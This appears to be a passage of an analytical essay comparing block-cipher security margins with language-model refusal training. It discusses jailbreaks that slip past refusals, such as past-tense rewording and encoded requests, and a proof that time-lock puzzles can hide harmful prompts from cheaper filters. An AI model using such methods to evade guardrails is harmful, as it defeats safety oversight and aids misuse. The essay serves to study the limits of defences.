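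Redesigning a cipher can also protect it against attacks its designers never considered, as IDEA's history suggests. But a designer can usually explain which property of the cipher provides the protection, whereas a developer tries new requests to find out how far a model's refusals extend. The results can be odd. For example, refusals have carried over from English to other languages but not from the present tense to the past. Generalisation therefore makes the average unfamiliar jailbreak less likely to work, but an attacker can still succeed by finding one exception.

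### What another round buys

RC5 shows how quickly extra rounds can add up. According to Kelsey and colleagues, differential attacks published in 1995 needed 2<sup>45</sup> chosen plaintexts for nine rounds and 2<sup>62</sup> for twelve. The three additional rounds multiplied the attacker's data by 2<sup>17</sup>, or about 131,000. The average factor per round was

$$\left(2^{17}\right)^{1/3} \approx 51.$$

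Going from nine rounds to twelve makes encryption only about a third slower. A year later, a better attack cut the requirement for twelve rounds by a factor of 512, to 2<sup>53</sup>, which cancelled the benefit of roughly one and a half rounds.

In 2026, Anthropic provided an unusual test of such margins by having Mythos Preview search for better attacks on several block ciphers.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Best earlier attack on that many rounds | New attack |
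|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2<sup>105</sup> chosen plaintexts | 200–800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | 2<sup>98</sup> plaintext pairs, 2<sup>86</sup> work | Under 2<sup>30</sup> plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Over 2<sup>70</sup> plaintext pairs, 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions | Practical |

The attack on 13 rounds of LEA went from impossible to easy, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds. The new AES attack is still far from practical. According to Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, it takes 2<sup>89</sup> operations after the attacker has obtained 2<sup>105</sup> chosen encryptions. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. Green suggests that block ciphers hold up well because their designers deliberately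 make them messy, leaving little structure for even a very capable attacker to exploit.

Nobody has found a comparable rule for refusal examples. In the past-tense repair, raising the share of refusals in the training mix from 5% to 30% nearly tripled over-refusal without measurably improving protection.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. To match the effect of adding one round to RC5, a new batch of training examples would have to lower the success rate to about 0.02%, and the next batch to about 0.0004%. In the one similar case so far, the AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart, and the later one took at least 42 times as long to break. But nobody can predict that another six months of work will multiply the time by 42 again, whereas a cipher designer can estimate how much harder another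 round will make a known attack.

This difference probably strengthens the warning most, because a developer who adds refusals of known jailbreaks has much less reason to expect protection from an unknown attack than a cipher designer who adds rounds.

### When something counts as broken

Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, writes that cryptographers have an "infamously low bar" for calling a standard broken. In the case of HAWK, Aumasson writes that the new attack reduced the estimated work of breaking one version from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to at most 2<sup>108</sup>, which is still impossible in practice. Even so, Green expects the result to end HAWK's chances of becoming a standard, because the larger keys needed to restore its security would remove the efficiency that was its main attraction.

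An exact definition doesn't always make a break easy to confirm. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. But the AES attack is only theoretical, and Anthropic reports that two researchers spent nearly a month checking what the model had worked out in a week. They still had an exact claim to check, which someone judging whether an answer is harmful does not have.

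Some jailbreaks do much less harm than others, which makes the warning from cipher design less serious for many subjects. An attacker who recovers a cipher key can read every message encrypted with it, whereas a jailbroken model may give an answer that is vague, wrong or available in any library. A model that gives a few such answers has failed only slightly. This difference is less reassuring for the most dangerous subjects, where one detailed answer could do great damage.

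### The missing key

Users of a cipher have different keys, and if somebody steals a key, its owner can replace it. A public model has no equivalent of a key, because a jailbreak that works for one user will often work for any other who types the same words.

Better training can't fully solve this problem. If 1,000 people send a model an identical question, 990 for good reasons and 10 to cause harm, the model can't distinguish the two groups from the question alone. It must either refuse and turn away 990 legitimate users, or answer and help 10 dangerous ones.

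A designer checking a cipher and a spy trying to break it could ask a model for the same analysis. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They also argued that searching for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

The lack of a key therefore makes the warning stronger, at least for requests that have both good and bad uses. A company can restore something like a key by looking at a user's earlier activity or verifying who the user is. But these checks add information that the wording doesn't contain, so they supplement refusal training rather than improve it.

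### Replacing a cipher and retraining a model

The Anthropic and OpenAI statement also shows how long cryptographic repairs take. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but said that NIST's "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not among them. They plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. So even two wealthy companies with a replacement ready expect an urgent migration to take months, whereas Sangfor could update its guardrail within a day.

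A new cipher can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency advisory warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An attacker can't save a hosted model's refusals and use a later jailbreak to turn them into harmful answers. A patch can't take back a harmful answer the model has already given, but it does stop attackers from using the same jailbreak to get more.

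This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone who downloaded them can keep the old version and try new jailbreaks on it indefinitely, just as someone who intercepts an encrypted message can keep trying to break it.

Both kinds of repair can introduce new problems. Anthropic recalls that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition for post-quantum schemes, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Retraining can also weaken a model against other attacks, as Sangfor's role-play update apparently did for attacks using mathematical symbols. The developer usually can't predict these side effects, so it has to run the tests again.

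Cryptographers increasingly want their systems to be as easy to update as a hosted model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, recommends building systems so that operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that this flexibility, rather than faith in any single algorithm, has become the measure of readiness.

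The warning from cipher design is weaker for hosted models, because developers can repair them quickly and an unforeseen jailbreak may work for only a few days. But the developer has to notice the jailbreak first, and an attacker who finds a valuable one has a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Filters that use less computation than the model

Adding or updating a separate filter is often the quickest repair, but to keep running costs low, the filter has to use less computation than the model it protects. Goldwasser and five colleagues proved that this limit can leave a gap in the defence that no such filter can close.

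They published the proof in July 2025. Sarah Ball and Frauke Kreuter, who also worked on the study of jailbreak vectors, were among them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The best-known version starts with a number $n$, the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$. The solver has to square a number $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

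$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows $p$ and $q$ and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, let $p = 3$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so $n$ is 33. A solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 33 and gets 16. The maker divides 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 directly. With large primes and a very large $t$, the solver has much more work to do, but the maker's work stays small.

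In the proof, such a puzzle locks up a harmful request. The locked request looks random, so it can replace the random word choices in a program that writes ordinary prompts, and the resulting prompt reads like any other. A model built for the purpose can recover the choices from the text, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one and could block such prompts only by blocking ordinary ones too.

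The cipher designers Preneel and colleagues warned that other attacks might exist. The proof goes further for filters of this kind, showing that another attack certainly exists if its assumptions hold.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles and of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that both exist but haven't proved it. Recent events have made the security of the best-known time-lock puzzle somewhat less certain, because it relies on a number $n$ of the same kind as in RSA, a widely used encryption method. If somebody found a fast way to factor $n$, the filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker.

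It is not public whether the newly found weaknesses affect RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they probably concern 256-bit elliptic curves, a different method, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing and advised people to assume that both methods are affected.

The proof doesn't depend on RSA alone, since cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic recently found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra structure. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and new support for the security of lattices without that structure.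 On the public evidence, it is still reasonable to assume that time-lock puzzles exist.

The filter must also use far less computation than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) limit the filter to $t^\varepsilon$ steps when the model takes $t$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the filter for a model that takes a trillion steps could take only a million. Real guardrails are usually much smaller than the models they protect, but seldom by that much, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

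Finally, the theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. This is still true of many guardrails, but not of Anthropic's newest system, whose probe reads the model's activations during generation. The theorem doesn't apply to that probe and gives no evidence that it is secure.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. It applies only where harm is difficult to recognise. Ball, Gluch and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore much less of a worry for a guardrail that looks for openly written weapons instructions.

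### What the proof leaves open

Quanta Magazine's headline goes further than the theorem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that filters fail for some models, including one they constructed, whose behaviour they concede may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body's filter has to work for every model, so one failure is enough. This holds for a regulator who can't inspect the models, but a developer only needs a filter that works for its own models.

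Contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues mention a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that exploited a type of flaw people had considered theoretical. According to Quanta Magazine, another group disguised requests in a form that several commercial models could decode but their filters could not. This worked without time-lock puzzles, so filters weaker than the models they protect can be a problem for ordinary models too.

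Neither result shows that refusal training must fail. A model can use all the computation that goes into understanding a request to decide whether to refuse it. Once it has solved the puzzle and recovered the harmful request, it could still refuse. The model in the proof complies because the researchers built it to comply. Whether a real model would refuse depends on how well its training generalises, which the theorem does not cover.
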